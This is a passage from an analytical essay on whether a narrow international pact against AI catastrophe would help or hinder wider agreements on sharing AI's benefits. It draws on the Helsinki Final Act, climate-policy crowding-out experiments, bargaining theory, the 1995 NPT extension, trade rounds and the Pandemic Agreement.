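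Samuel Moyn's *The Last Utopia* (2010) suggests a further reason for caution, because it dates the rise of human rights to the 1970s, when people in many countries were losing faith in socialism and other grand schemes. If he is right, many dissidents might have taken up human rights without the conference. Sakharov and two colleagues had already founded a human-rights committee in Moscow in 1970. At the end of 1975, before any Helsinki group had formed, the KGB counted 850 political prisoners, according to figures from Savranskaya that Badalassi and Snyder quote.

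Historians tend to find influence where they look for it. A scholar who works in the files of Helsinki Watch is likely to emphasise activists, while one who studies bank loans is likely to emphasise debt. Pap (2025) notes that Badalassi and Snyder's volume criticises the "Kissingerization" of Cold War history and pays more attention to activists and mid-level diplomats. This focus corrects one bias but could introduce another by overstating the influence of these groups.

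### Evidence that separates the accounts

If the Act had a strong influence, countries with active monitoring groups should have made more concessions than countries without them. If economic weakness mattered more, countries with more debt should have made more concessions. The table compares six communist countries using rough ratings.

| | Signed the Act | Groups that used it | Reliance on Western loans | What the government did |
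|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Yes | Strong | High | Crushed the Solidarity trade union in 1981, negotiated with it in 1989 |
| Hungary | Yes | Small | High | Eased travel early and freed it almost completely by 1988 |
| East Germany | Yes | Few groups, many people applying to leave | High | Let tens of thousands emigrate in 1984 |
| Czechoslovakia | Yes | Charter 77 | Low | Conceded little until November 1989 |
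| Romania | Yes | Almost none | Low by 1989, after repaying its debts | Conceded little until its violent overthrow in December 1989 |
| Albania | No | None | None | Legalised opposition parties in December 1990 |

Before 1989, concessions were more closely tied to a country's debt than to its activism. Czechoslovakia had the bloc's most famous activist group but one of its harshest border regimes, while Hungary had only a small opposition but the freest travel. Bencsik cites several historians who draw similar conclusions. Robert Brier denies that Helsinki created the dissident movements, Douglas Selvage finds that governments successfully suppressed them until 1982, and Csaba Békés thinks the economic basket had much larger consequences than the humanitarian one.

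Neither explanation fully accounts for the collapse. Albania had stayed out of the conference and had no Western loans to lose, but its one-party system ended within about a year of the others. Mongolia, a Soviet ally in Asia that had not signed the Act either, held multiparty elections in July 1990. But both countries followed the example of eastern Europe, so their revolutions might not have happened without the earlier ones.

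The Act may have made more difference to what followed the fall of communist rule. Through Charter 77, a group of Czechoslovaks had worked together for years and agreed on basic principles, and one of them, Václav Havel, became president within weeks. Romania had no such group, and former communists took over after more than a thousand people had died. Romania had also been more repressive, which could explain both the lack of a group and the bloodshed.

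Historians explain East Germany's decision to let so many people leave in 1984 differently. Morgan counts it as a case where a government felt compelled, at least in part, to honour the Act. Bencsik gives money and embarrassment a larger role. West Germany had arranged a loan of a billion marks the year before, and East Germans were seeking asylum in Western embassies. The government also liked to get rid of its most determined opponents this way.

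These explanations are compatible. A government that needs a loan has a reason to concede something, and the Act set out what Western governments could ask for. Bencsik concludes that the economic basket, the humanitarian basket and Soviet overspending worked together. This account seems the most convincing because it explains why the same promises achieved so little in Czechoslovakia, which needed Western money less.

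The evidence about Gorbachev is harder to interpret. He told the Politburo that the third basket obliged the country to stop jamming foreign radio stations. He also overruled the chief of the general staff and ordered the army to comply with the Act's rules on military openness. Both episodes show that the Act was useful in arguments with hardliners. To show that it changed his aims, historians would need evidence that he had opposed these measures until he took the promises seriously. Morgan concedes that Gorbachev might well have followed the same policies without the conference.

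Zubok mentions China as a problem for explanations based on ideas. Its leaders always rejected principles like those of the Final Act, and they stayed in power. China also had a growing economy and used force in 1989, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Helsinki.

Judgments of the Act also depend on when people made them. In 1975 many American conservatives saw it as a gift to Moscow, and Reagan, not yet president, called it a "stamp of approval" on Soviet rule over captive nations. The record of arrests would have supported that view in 1983. By 1990 the Act looked like a triumph, partly because people knew the outcome.

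### A broad agreement from the start

Helsinki is better evidence for issue linkage than for starting with survival alone. The conference worked by consensus, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed every clause on rights. Underdal's law would predict such vetoes if the delegates had considered each clause on its own merits. But Brezhnev would have lost his conference if he had used the veto. Western governments sent relatively junior diplomats to show that they could walk away, while he kept pressing for a quick result.

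If Western governments had accepted the two-item agenda of 1969, dissidents could still have quoted the United Nations' two human-rights covenants, which the Soviet Union ratified in 1973. The covenants were legally binding, unlike the Final Act, and Charter 77 cited them as well as the Final Act. But they did not lead to meetings every few years between Soviet diplomats and Western governments that could also offer trade and credit. This suggests that the Final Act's review meetings and its link to other issues mattered more than legal force.

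In the terms used for treaties, the Act was wide but shallow, covering many aims in 1975 while requiring almost no change in anyone's behavior. Over the next fifteen years its members made the promises more specific and agreed on procedures for checking them. This is nearly the opposite of Bayer's plan for AI, which starts with a narrow but firm pact. Helsinki supports one part of the stepping-stone view, that regular meetings can give force to promises that some governments made insincerely. It gives no reason to think the delegates would have taken up human rights if the original text had left them out.

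It would also be difficult to repeat. Brezhnev signed because he thought nobody could hold him to the promises. Governments that know what happened next will put the chance of being held to them higher, and in the calculation above a rise from 10% to 30% was enough to make signing a mistake. China's leaders would probably think of the Soviet example if somebody proposed a human-rights clause in an AI treaty.

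The Act's breadth also had limits, since it extended mainly to the subjects that the more skilful negotiators preferred. Western governments cared about civil liberties and the movement of people and ideas, and they left out the economic and social rights that communist states traditionally emphasised. Morgan thinks the Act reinforced the failure of human-rights talk to deal with inequality, which Moyn criticises in *Not Enough*. Soviet negotiators could have insisted on a right to immigrate as well as to emigrate, which Morgan points out NATO countries could hardly have honoured.

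### Did arms control make the bargain possible?

A defender of the stepping-stone view could reply that the process began before 1969. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers agreed on the Partial Test Ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. Perhaps these narrow agreements made a broad one possible.

There is some evidence for this, especially from Germany. Niedhart recounts that Brandt would not agree to the conference until there was a treaty between the two German states and an agreement on Berlin among the four occupying powers. Both dealt largely with security and came before the broader talks. Fried adds that détente brought more Western students, journalists and diplomats to Moscow, where they met dissidents. When the Helsinki groups appeared, the groups already knew people who could carry their reports abroad. The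 KGB's restraint in 1975 and 1976 also depended on Soviet leaders having a détente they wanted to protect.

But Kissinger, who did most to negotiate arms control for the United States, had little interest in widening it. He feared that demands about human rights would disturb the nuclear talks, according to the London Review of Books' *Heresy from Lesser Voices*. He worked behind the scenes with Soviet diplomats to counter some of the West Europeans' efforts, and complained that "our allies are getting totally obnoxious". The West Europeans and Canadians pressed for the rights clauses and wanted to move beyond the Cold War, while Kissinger was trying to keep it stable.

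Arms control therefore probably helped by making the superpowers less afraid of each other, but others had to ask for wider commitments. Arms control might not have been essential, since the Soviet Union had proposed a conference in the 1950s, before any of these treaties existed. Nobody can say whether Western governments would have attended one in 1969 without the treaties.

Negotiators of an AI pact might share Kissinger's fear that disputes over human rights would obstruct arms control. Nixon and Brezhnev kept disarmament off the Helsinki agenda, so a quarrel over family visits could not directly hold up an agreement on missiles. Relations still worsened from 1977, when President Carter made human rights a priority. The US Senate never approved the 1979 missile treaty, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December was a more immediate cause than anything in the third basket.

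The Helsinki process later produced a useful security agreement too. In Stockholm in 1986, its members agreed to give advance notice of large military exercises and to let other countries send inspectors at short notice. The Soviet Union had long resisted such inspections, including in the test-ban talks of 1963. Discussing human rights in the same process evidently did not prevent the agreement, but Gorbachev's new policies contributed a lot to it, so the broad agenda may deserve little of the credit.

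### What has lasted

The human-rights conference that Moscow had offered to host opened there in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The review meetings became a permanent body, now called the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has observed elections in many countries. The political freedoms promised at Helsinki and Paris have survived in much of central Europe for more than three decades.

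Activists revived the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1989, and in 2006 the National Security Archive described it as Russia's oldest functioning human-rights organisation. On 25 January 2023 a Moscow court ordered the group to dissolve, after the justice ministry complained that it worked outside the city where it was registered.

Russia also broke the promise about frontiers when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A government ready to invade its neighbour would probably also have broken a pact that covered only borders. Such a pact might still have kept the peace for longer if the human-rights clauses were what turned Moscow against the settlement.

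Writers marking the Act's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 still disagreed about its importance. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act* calls it a masterpiece of diplomacy that encouraged dissidents and helped corrode the Soviet empire. Lucas replies that some Western liberals overrate it because they would rather not credit Reagan and Thatcher. He accepts that the wider thaw, including West Germany's treaties, probably contributed something. Poland's communists had long told people that only Soviet protection stopped the Germans from taking back their lost territories. That argument lost much of its force once West Germany accepted the border. In this case, the recognition of frontiers, the narrowest part of the settlement, also weakened communist rule.

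## Whether a limited success weakens or builds support for further action

Historians can't know whether frightened parents in the 1960s would have kept demanding a full test ban without the Partial Test Ban, but researchers can test on a small scale how a limited success affects support for further action. They tell some people about a modest measure, tell others nothing, and compare what the two groups then want. Most of these experiments concern climate policy.

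Suppose a voter who wants poorer countries to share the gains from AI reads that governments have signed a pact against losing control of it. She might worry so much about extinction that she worries less about unfairness (displaced concern). She might worry about unfairness as much as before but prefer the pact, which costs her nothing, to a tax that would pay for computers abroad (substitution). Or she might decide that governments have dealt with AI and stop following the subject (a sense that the job is done). Researchers often use "crowding out" to cover both substitution and the sense that the job is done.

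### Displaced concern

Critics of talk about extinction often say it distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

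People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of its capacity to cause present harms did not fall and, if anything, rose too, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

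In the second experiment, however, with 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter 0.42 points less, on a ten-point scale, if they happened. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. That result would be surprising if the true effect were a fall of much more than 0.2 points.

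*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the finding as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The experiments also tested reactions to news of a danger. People might react quite differently to a survival pact, which would bring news that governments had reduced one.

### Substitution

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein came closer to this situation in six experiments published in 2019. They asked people to imagine being policymakers and decide whether to support a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some versions also offered a "nudge", a rule that would put households on renewable electricity unless they opted out. Participants could support both measures.

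The table shows how many people supported the tax. The first five rows compare people who could choose only the tax with people who could also choose the nudge. In the last three, everyone considered both measures, but in different orders.

| Participants | Tax alone, or tax first | With the nudge, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online | 72% | 63% (not significant) |
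| 399 people, told more about the tax's cost | 46% | 38% (not significant) |
| 402 people, told more about the tax's cost | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, as above, but with a nudge about pensions | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people online | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public-policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 people online | 70% | 60% (not significant) |

Support for the tax fell in every comparison involving the energy nudge, though three of the falls are small enough to be chance. Support for the nudge did not fall when people considered the tax first, so the effect runs only from the painless nudge to the costly tax.

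The row about pensions is the most useful one for survival agreements. A nudge to save for retirement did not change support for a carbon tax, so people seem to substitute one measure for another only when they think both address the same problem. By that logic, a weak pact on AI safety is more likely to reduce support for a strict one than to reduce support for sharing AI's profits. It could still reduce support for profit-sharing if voters see safety and profit-sharing as the single problem of regulating AI.

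The effect was also easy to remove. In the last experiment, the researchers told another group that the nudge would make only a small difference to emissions. In that group, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of people who considered the nudge first without this information, and support for the nudge stayed about the same. Telling people that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well. A government that signed a survival pact could likewise say what the pact left undone, but it would have no reason to if it wanted to claim success and stop there.

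### A sense that the job is done

Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan. Those who first went through a checklist of what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel argues that the checklist gave them a sense of sufficient progress.

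This may not carry over well to treaties. Someone who has sat through a summer without air conditioning may feel they have done their share and that a tax would be unfair, but hardly any voter will have made a sacrifice for an AI pact.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, found it in New Zealand. Their 1,846 participants owned small rural properties, according to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, and those who first read about saving energy and reducing waste were less supportive of climate policy for farming. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, in *Costly Distractions*, suggest that personal and political solutions compete for people's limited attention.

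*Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy. Support fell only under certain conditions, including that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals instead of industry.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found that asking people to consider lifestyle changes made no significant difference to their support for government action. In the first experiment, 303 Iranian and 308 Australian students rated ten climate measures, in varying mixtures of lifestyle changes and government policies. In the second, about 600 Australians from the general population rated either lifestyle changes or government policies, or took a science quiz instead.

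The first of these experiments had only about 100 people per group in each country, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the average in the 2019 experiments. The second was large enough that it would probably have detected one. Neither offered people a nudge or asked them to list their own sacrifices, so neither repeats the earlier designs exactly. Ghasemi and colleagues report that Australians who said they often came across lifestyle advice in daily life were slightly less supportive of climate policy, but this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

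Crowding out therefore seems real but modest, and it depends heavily on how people hear about the smaller measure. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. But all of these studies measure opinions at one sitting, while the ceiling view is about what happens over decades.

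### How modest policies create supporters

Research on how countries build up their climate policies covers those longer periods and is more encouraging. Economists generally regard a price on carbon as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments have usually begun with subsidies and standards. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argue in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* that this order helped in California and the European Union. The early policies created businesses with an interest in cutting emissions and made clean technology cheaper, which reduced opposition to stricter rules.

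*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) traces the process in Germany and California. In 2000 German solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. A new law guaranteed producers a fixed price, so companies built more panels and learned to build them more cheaply. As costs fell, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, and later aimed for at least 80% by 2050.

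The new companies also defended the policies that had helped them. In 2010 opponents of California's greenhouse-gas rules put a measure on the ballot that would have effectively repealed the rules, and green businesses played a prominent part in defeating it. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) uses the political scientist Nina Kelsey's term "green spiral" for this kind of feedback, in which policy helps an industry grow and the industry then lobbies for more policy. DuPont's support for phasing out CFCs, one of the conditions Young identified, is a similar case.

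Government agencies changed too. Germany founded its environment ministry after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, mainly to deal with nuclear safety, and its staff knew little about energy. In 1991 the ministry took charge of a small scheme for renewable power. Its staff used what they learned to design the much larger scheme that became law in 2000, and then commissioned studies arguing that renewables could supply a large share of the country's energy by mid-century.

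A modest policy might lower public enthusiasm slightly and still lead to a stricter one, because a few thousand people whose jobs depend on it can keep pressing for more long after everybody else has lost interest.

Pahle and colleagues distinguish "ratcheting up", where a policy becomes stricter, from "ratcheting out", where it spreads to other sectors, issues or places. California ratcheted out when it extended its emissions limits from cars to the whole economy. That was still climate policy, but the state later added a concern for fairness. Environmental justice campaigners had opposed emissions trading because they feared it would leave pollution concentrated near the people they represented. The state now auctions emission permits and must spend 25% of the revenue in disadvantaged communities. Pahle and colleagues suspect that concessions like this have helped the programme last. As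 with the ozone fund, fairness was added because the people who cared about it could obstruct the policy.

Early supporters can also oppose further action. Some evidence suggests that German renewable-energy companies oppose a stricter carbon price because it would replace the subsidies they depend on. Pahle and his co-authors call this a bad lock-in but admit that it is hard to prove that one policy caused the next.

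*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) looked at large emitters that eventually adopted a national carbon price and found that all of them did so late, after other climate policies. Modest early policies therefore don't rule out a carbon price later, but the study can't show how often they lead to one because its sample excludes countries that started modestly and stopped there.

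The order also works only if the later step comes soon enough. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues simulated an American strategy that begins with subsidies and introduces a carbon price later. Peng reports in *What About Emissions?* that if the carbon price is introduced within ten years, the price needed in 2050 is 11% higher than if it had been in place from the start. If it takes twenty years, the price needed can be up to 40% higher. The subsidies helped new industries grow but did not substantially weaken the old ones. The model covers costs and emissions, so it provides little evidence about whether politicians would ever introduce the carbon price.

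Unlike these policies, which begin with subsidies, a survival pact on AI begins with a ban on dangerous AI. A ban takes something away from people, so at first it creates more opponents than supporters. Its supporters would be inspectors, companies that make equipment for monitoring chips, and laboratories that test models for safety. They would have good reason to want stricter monitoring, but no particular reason to want poorer countries to get a share of the profits. Sequencing therefore suggests that a survival pact could deepen, but gives much less reason to expect it to widen. A pact that gave universities in poorer countries even a little computing time would create a group with an interest in asking for more.

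### From voters to governments

The graduates of the public-policy school reacted to the nudge about as strongly as everyone else, although professionals might be expected to be less easily satisfied than the public. More than half of the 641 graduates in that experiment had held jobs that involved public policy, and the effect appeared among them too, for both pensions and climate. Their decisions were hypothetical, however, whereas a real official would have had to answer to colleagues, lobbyists and a minister.

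A survival treaty could distract governments from other AI problems either more or less than it distracts individuals. A voter can worry about extinction and unfair wages at the same time, but a foreign ministry with ten people working on AI may have to move eight of them to the survival talks. Work on fairness could then stop even if concern about it stayed the same, and a survey like the one by Hoes and Gilardi would not detect the change. On the other hand, an office whose whole job is sharing the benefits of AI will not decide that the problem is solved because another office has signed a treaty. Whether a treaty diverts attention may depend more on whether such offices exist and keep their budgets than on individual psychology.

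Public opinion also affects policy more in some countries than in others, so even a large effect on American voters would be little evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

### How to test the claim on AI

A direct test would start with people who have not heard of any AI treaty. Researchers could randomly divide them into five groups. They would tell the first group that governments had signed a pact against losing control of AI, tell the second that talks were still going on, and tell the third nothing. The last two groups would read about the signed pact with one added sentence, saying either that it did nothing about sharing AI's benefits or that it was a first step towards sharing them.

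To distinguish the three effects, researchers would ask how much people worry about AI's present harms, whether they think governments have done enough, and whether they would support a measure that costs them money, such as a tax of $50 a year to provide computing power to poorer countries. If support for the tax fell while worry stayed the same and few people thought governments had done enough, substitution would be the likely cause. About 1,600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45%. Asking the same people again six months later would show whether the effect lasted.

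To test the effect on governments, researchers could run simulated negotiations with serving or retired diplomats. Half of the groups would begin with a survival pact in force, and all would then negotiate over access to computing power. Before the talks began, each diplomat would privately write down what they hoped to achieve. If those with a pact hoped for less than the others, the pact had lowered their ambitions. If they hoped for as much but obtained less, it had probably weakened their bargaining position.

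Once a real pact existed, researchers could check whether its members had dropped aims from their drafts and instructions. They would have to collect the earlier versions in advance, since a government that has dropped an aim may be reluctant to admit it ever had one.

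## Postponing the division of benefits and losing the power to bargain

A country that signs a survival pact before the parties have agreed how to divide the benefits gives up bargaining power. How much it loses depends on what it could have obtained by holding out.

### What a signature is worth

Suppose a pact against catastrophe is worth 100 to a leading state and 50 to a weaker state whose signature is required. Without the pact, both get 0. The total gain is 150. If the states split it equally, each gets 75, so the leader transfers 25 to the weaker state, perhaps in money or computing time.

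Now suppose the weaker state signs first, cannot withdraw, and leaves the payment for later. The leader already has its 100, and the weaker state has nothing left to withhold, so the payment falls to 0.

The weaker state could claim 25 only because it gained less from the pact than the leader did. If survival is worth 100 to each of them, an equal split of the 200 total gives each 100 without any payment, and the weaker state loses nothing by signing early.

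| Value to the leader | Value to the weaker state | Payment if they bargain before signing | Payment if they bargain afterwards | Insisting is a mistake if the risk of collapse is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 0 | above 67% |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 0 | above 33% |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 0 | above 11% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | (nothing to insist on) |

The last column assumes that the weaker state could have signed without payment, and that if it insists on payment, it gets either the full amount or no pact.

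Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) describes a similar pattern in climate talks. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can limit its emissions cheaply, so it gets a smaller emissions allowance. A country that has invested less can hold up the talks until it gets better terms. Governments that foresee this invest less beforehand, and they can end up worse off than if nobody had negotiated. By the same logic, a government in talks about AI would gain by seeming unconcerned about extinction.

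Some countries would gain less from a pact. If advanced AI could bring medical advice to villages without a doctor, those villages would lose more from a ban than Geneva would. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the pact may be worth nearly as much to the villagers as to Geneva. The more purely a pact is about survival, the less any country can demand in return for signing it.

The weaker state's threat to refuse is also hard to believe. If the leader offers nothing and ends the discussion, the weaker state gets 50 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it should sign. Its threat would be believable only if it could commit itself to refusing, for example through a parliament that will not ratify the pact without a payment, or if it could wait longer than the leader.

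Waiting may itself cause the catastrophe. If holding out takes six months and the risk of catastrophe is 2% a month, the chance of getting through safely is about 89%. The weaker state's expected result rises from 50 to about 66, so holding out is worthwhile for it. But the leader's expected result falls from 100 to about 66, and together they lose about 17 of the original 150. The leader could have avoided this by conceding 25 on the first day, so the weaker state isn't solely to blame for the delay.

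### Why a promise to pay later is hard to believe

The leader might promise to pay after the weaker state signs. Both would benefit if the weaker state could rely on that promise, but the leader will gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when war costs both sides and some settlement would leave both better off. One reason is that a state may not trust its rival to keep the settlement once power has shifted. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use the advantage to demand more. Signing a survival pact can likewise be a concession that weakens a state in every later negotiation. In a 1998 article, Fearon added that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last, because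 they have to live with the terms for longer.

Robert Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large and rapid shifts in power explain many such failures. A state that is about to become stronger would like to buy off its rival, but it can hand over only a limited amount now and can't commit itself to handing over the rest later. In the example, power shifts the moment the weaker state signs. There is no problem if the leader can transfer all 25 that day, but if it can spare only 5 a year for five years, the weaker state can count on only the first 5.

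The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson applied the idea to revolutions in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). When crowds threaten a rich elite, the elite can promise to share its wealth, but everyone knows it can break that promise once the crowds go home. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave poor people the vote because, unlike a promise, it offered them a lasting say over taxes. Similarly, a permanent vote on how to share a treaty's benefits may be worth more than a generous pledge.

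The two states can also carry out the pact in stages. They could divide it into five steps, each worth 20 to the leader and 10 to the weaker state, with the leader paying 5 before each step. If the leader stops paying after the second step, the weaker state has received 10 in payments and can still withhold the other three steps. Staging suits inspections or cuts in the number of chips better than a ban on superintelligence, which protects nobody until it is complete.

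Another remedy is a continuing veto, for example a pact that expires unless its members renew it. The weaker state can then bargain again at every renewal, but an unrelated quarrel might cause the pact to lapse. In Harstad's model, countries that expect to renegotiate soon also have a reason to invest too little. He finds that long commitments reduce this problem, though nobody knows what the limits should be several decades from now.

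Finally, the leader can pay in advance. This removes its temptation to cheat, but the weaker state may then be tempted to take the money and not ratify. A third party could hold the money until ratification. The Montreal Protocol's fund was closer to payment by instalments, since its first budget covered three years.

### Disarmament and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 asked most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons immediately. In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and Article VI, which requires good-faith negotiations on nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline or numerical target.

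The superpowers wanted the treaty to be permanent from the start. Italy, Switzerland and others refused to commit themselves indefinitely without disarmament, so the negotiators agreed that the treaty would run for 25 years and that a conference would then decide how long to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons could therefore still bargain by withholding their support for a long extension.

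When that conference met in New York in April 1995, the United States and its allies wanted a permanent extension without conditions. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* recounts that many developing countries feared this would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals for ever. Campaigners such as the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation wanted limited extensions that depended on progress towards disarmament, and saw the conference as a unique chance to apply pressure.

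The Americans did not clearly have the votes. Du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, cites a survey by two campaign groups of delegations' statements, which found between 63 and 73 delegations in favour of an unconditional permanent extension and about 92 that preferred something else or were undecided. Du Preez was a South African delegate, and his foreign ministry had favoured a series of fixed periods, with a vote before each new one.

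South Africa's deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, overruled the ministry. He thought the treaty was too important to risk because freedom from nuclear annihilation was comparable to a basic human right. His reasoning illustrates the credibility problem, since a government that values the treaty's protection so highly can't convincingly threaten to give it up. Mbeki asked instead for a set of principles that would carry moral weight, and two officials drafted them overnight.

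The conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. It also adopted a version of the South African principles, a stronger review process, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. None of these gave anyone a way to enforce disarmament.

American pressure played some part. Officials reminded Mexico, for example, that the United States had just rescued its economy. Du Preez finds no evidence that such pressure changed Mbeki's mind. The American government also argued that the treaty would stay in force even if the conference decided nothing. If so, blocking a decision would have gained the opponents very little.

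Countries without nuclear weapons did get something for their consent. The principles called for the full test ban that governments agreed on in 1996. The non-nuclear countries won further promises even after the treaty became permanent. At the 2000 review conference, a group of mostly middle-sized states, including South Africa, got the nuclear powers to accept 13 practical steps and an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

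They had much less success getting the nuclear powers to keep these promises. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of the cuts came from decisions the United States and Russia made around the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that these arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that none of the nuclear-armed states are negotiating any.

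The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as had those of 2015 and 2022. By then the draft was much weaker. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that delegates had removed or watered down passages including the principle that permanent extension does not mean permanent possession. Kimball reports that the five recognised nuclear powers had insisted on removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes how they also struck out milder requests for transparency.

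Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, instead attributes all three failures to deadlock over a single regional issue at each conference. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) largely supports this. In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. The failures are therefore weak evidence that countries lost out by giving up their leverage. The 2015 dispute is an exception, because it concerned a conference on the Middle East zone. The resolution on that zone was part of the 1995 deal that made the treaty permanent, and twenty years later its supporters were still trying to get it implemented.

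The weakened draft is better evidence. Countries without nuclear weapons could refuse to endorse it, but the treaty would still bind them, so their refusal did the nuclear powers little harm. The non-nuclear countries can still threaten to leave, since Article X allows withdrawal, and du Preez worries that some may consider it. But a country that left would risk its neighbours leaving too.

The states without nuclear weapons might not have won more by insisting earlier, because the superpowers were in an arms race in 1968 and a demand for disarmament dates would probably have ended the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The more modest demand for a 25-year limit on the treaty succeeded.

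The answer for 1995 is less clear. Du Preez notes that a 25-year extension would have forced members to agree on another period at the 2022 conference, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and doubts that they could have done so. That is a serious objection to any plan that required a vote to keep the treaty in force. But some delegations had discussed a version in which the treaty would renew automatically unless a majority voted against renewal. Under that rule, the treaty would have survived the 2022 deadlock, and countries without nuclear weapons, who are the great majority, would have kept some leverage. They could probably have struck a somewhat better bargain in 1995 without losing the treaty, though the nuclear powers might have guessed that the majority would never vote to end it.

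### The Uruguay and Doha rounds

Trade talks show what happens to different kinds of promise, although they are not about survival. In the Uruguay Round (1986–1994), which created the World Trade Organization, developing countries accepted new rules on services and intellectual property, including patents on medicines. In return, rich countries promised to end their quotas on imported textiles and clothing and to begin opening their farm markets.

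The textile agreement set a timetable for ending quotas by 1 January 2005, and they ended on schedule. Rich countries did leave the products they most wanted to protect until the last day, and the United States and the European Union restrained imports of Chinese clothing for a few years afterwards.

Rich countries accepted some limits on farm tariffs and subsidies, and everyone promised to start new talks on farming by 2000. Those talks became part of the Doha Round, which ministers launched in November 2001 and meant to finish by January 2005. A meeting in Cancún collapsed in 2003. Another failed in Geneva in July 2008, when the United States and India could not agree on how freely developing countries might raise tariffs to protect their farmers from a surge of imports. In Nairobi in 2015, members agreed to abolish subsidies for farm exports but could not agree even to reaffirm the aims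 of the Doha Round, and they have never reached an overall deal.

The textile promise had a date and required no further consent, while the promise of farm talks depended on everyone agreeing again. This difference probably helps explain why the textile promise did so much better, but it isn't the full explanation, because farmers also had more political influence than textile workers in many rich countries.

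Developing countries kept some leverage after 1994 because rich countries soon wanted something else from them. The Doha Round could not begin without their consent, and before giving it they obtained a declaration that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. A party that signs away its leverage can regain some if the others need its consent again, but that might not happen under a survival pact that works by itself once everyone has signed.

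The Uruguay Round of trade talks is good evidence that insisting on terms before signing can work. When ministers met in Brussels in December 1990 to finish the round, Latin American farm exporters refused to continue because the European Community would not offer more on agriculture, and the talks broke down. The Community reformed its farm subsidies in 1992, partly for budgetary reasons, and the final deal required more on agriculture than it had been willing to offer in Brussels. Holding out delayed the agreement by about three years. In trade, such a delay means lost income, but if the pact were against an imminent danger, the parties could all die before signing it.

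The exporters could not have insisted indefinitely. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the old trade agreement and join the new organisation, so any country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. In the worked example, this is like leaving the weaker state at −50 instead of 0 if it refuses. It then gains 100 by signing, the same as the leader, so an equal split of the gains no longer requires any payment.

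### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is the closest of these cases to a survival agreement, and governments are still negotiating the part they postponed. Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* recounts that they adopted the main text on 20 May 2025 after three years of talks and left the hardest question to an annex. Countries are to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly and get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them in exchange. The main text already sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20% of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to specify who must sign a contract, when, and on what terms.

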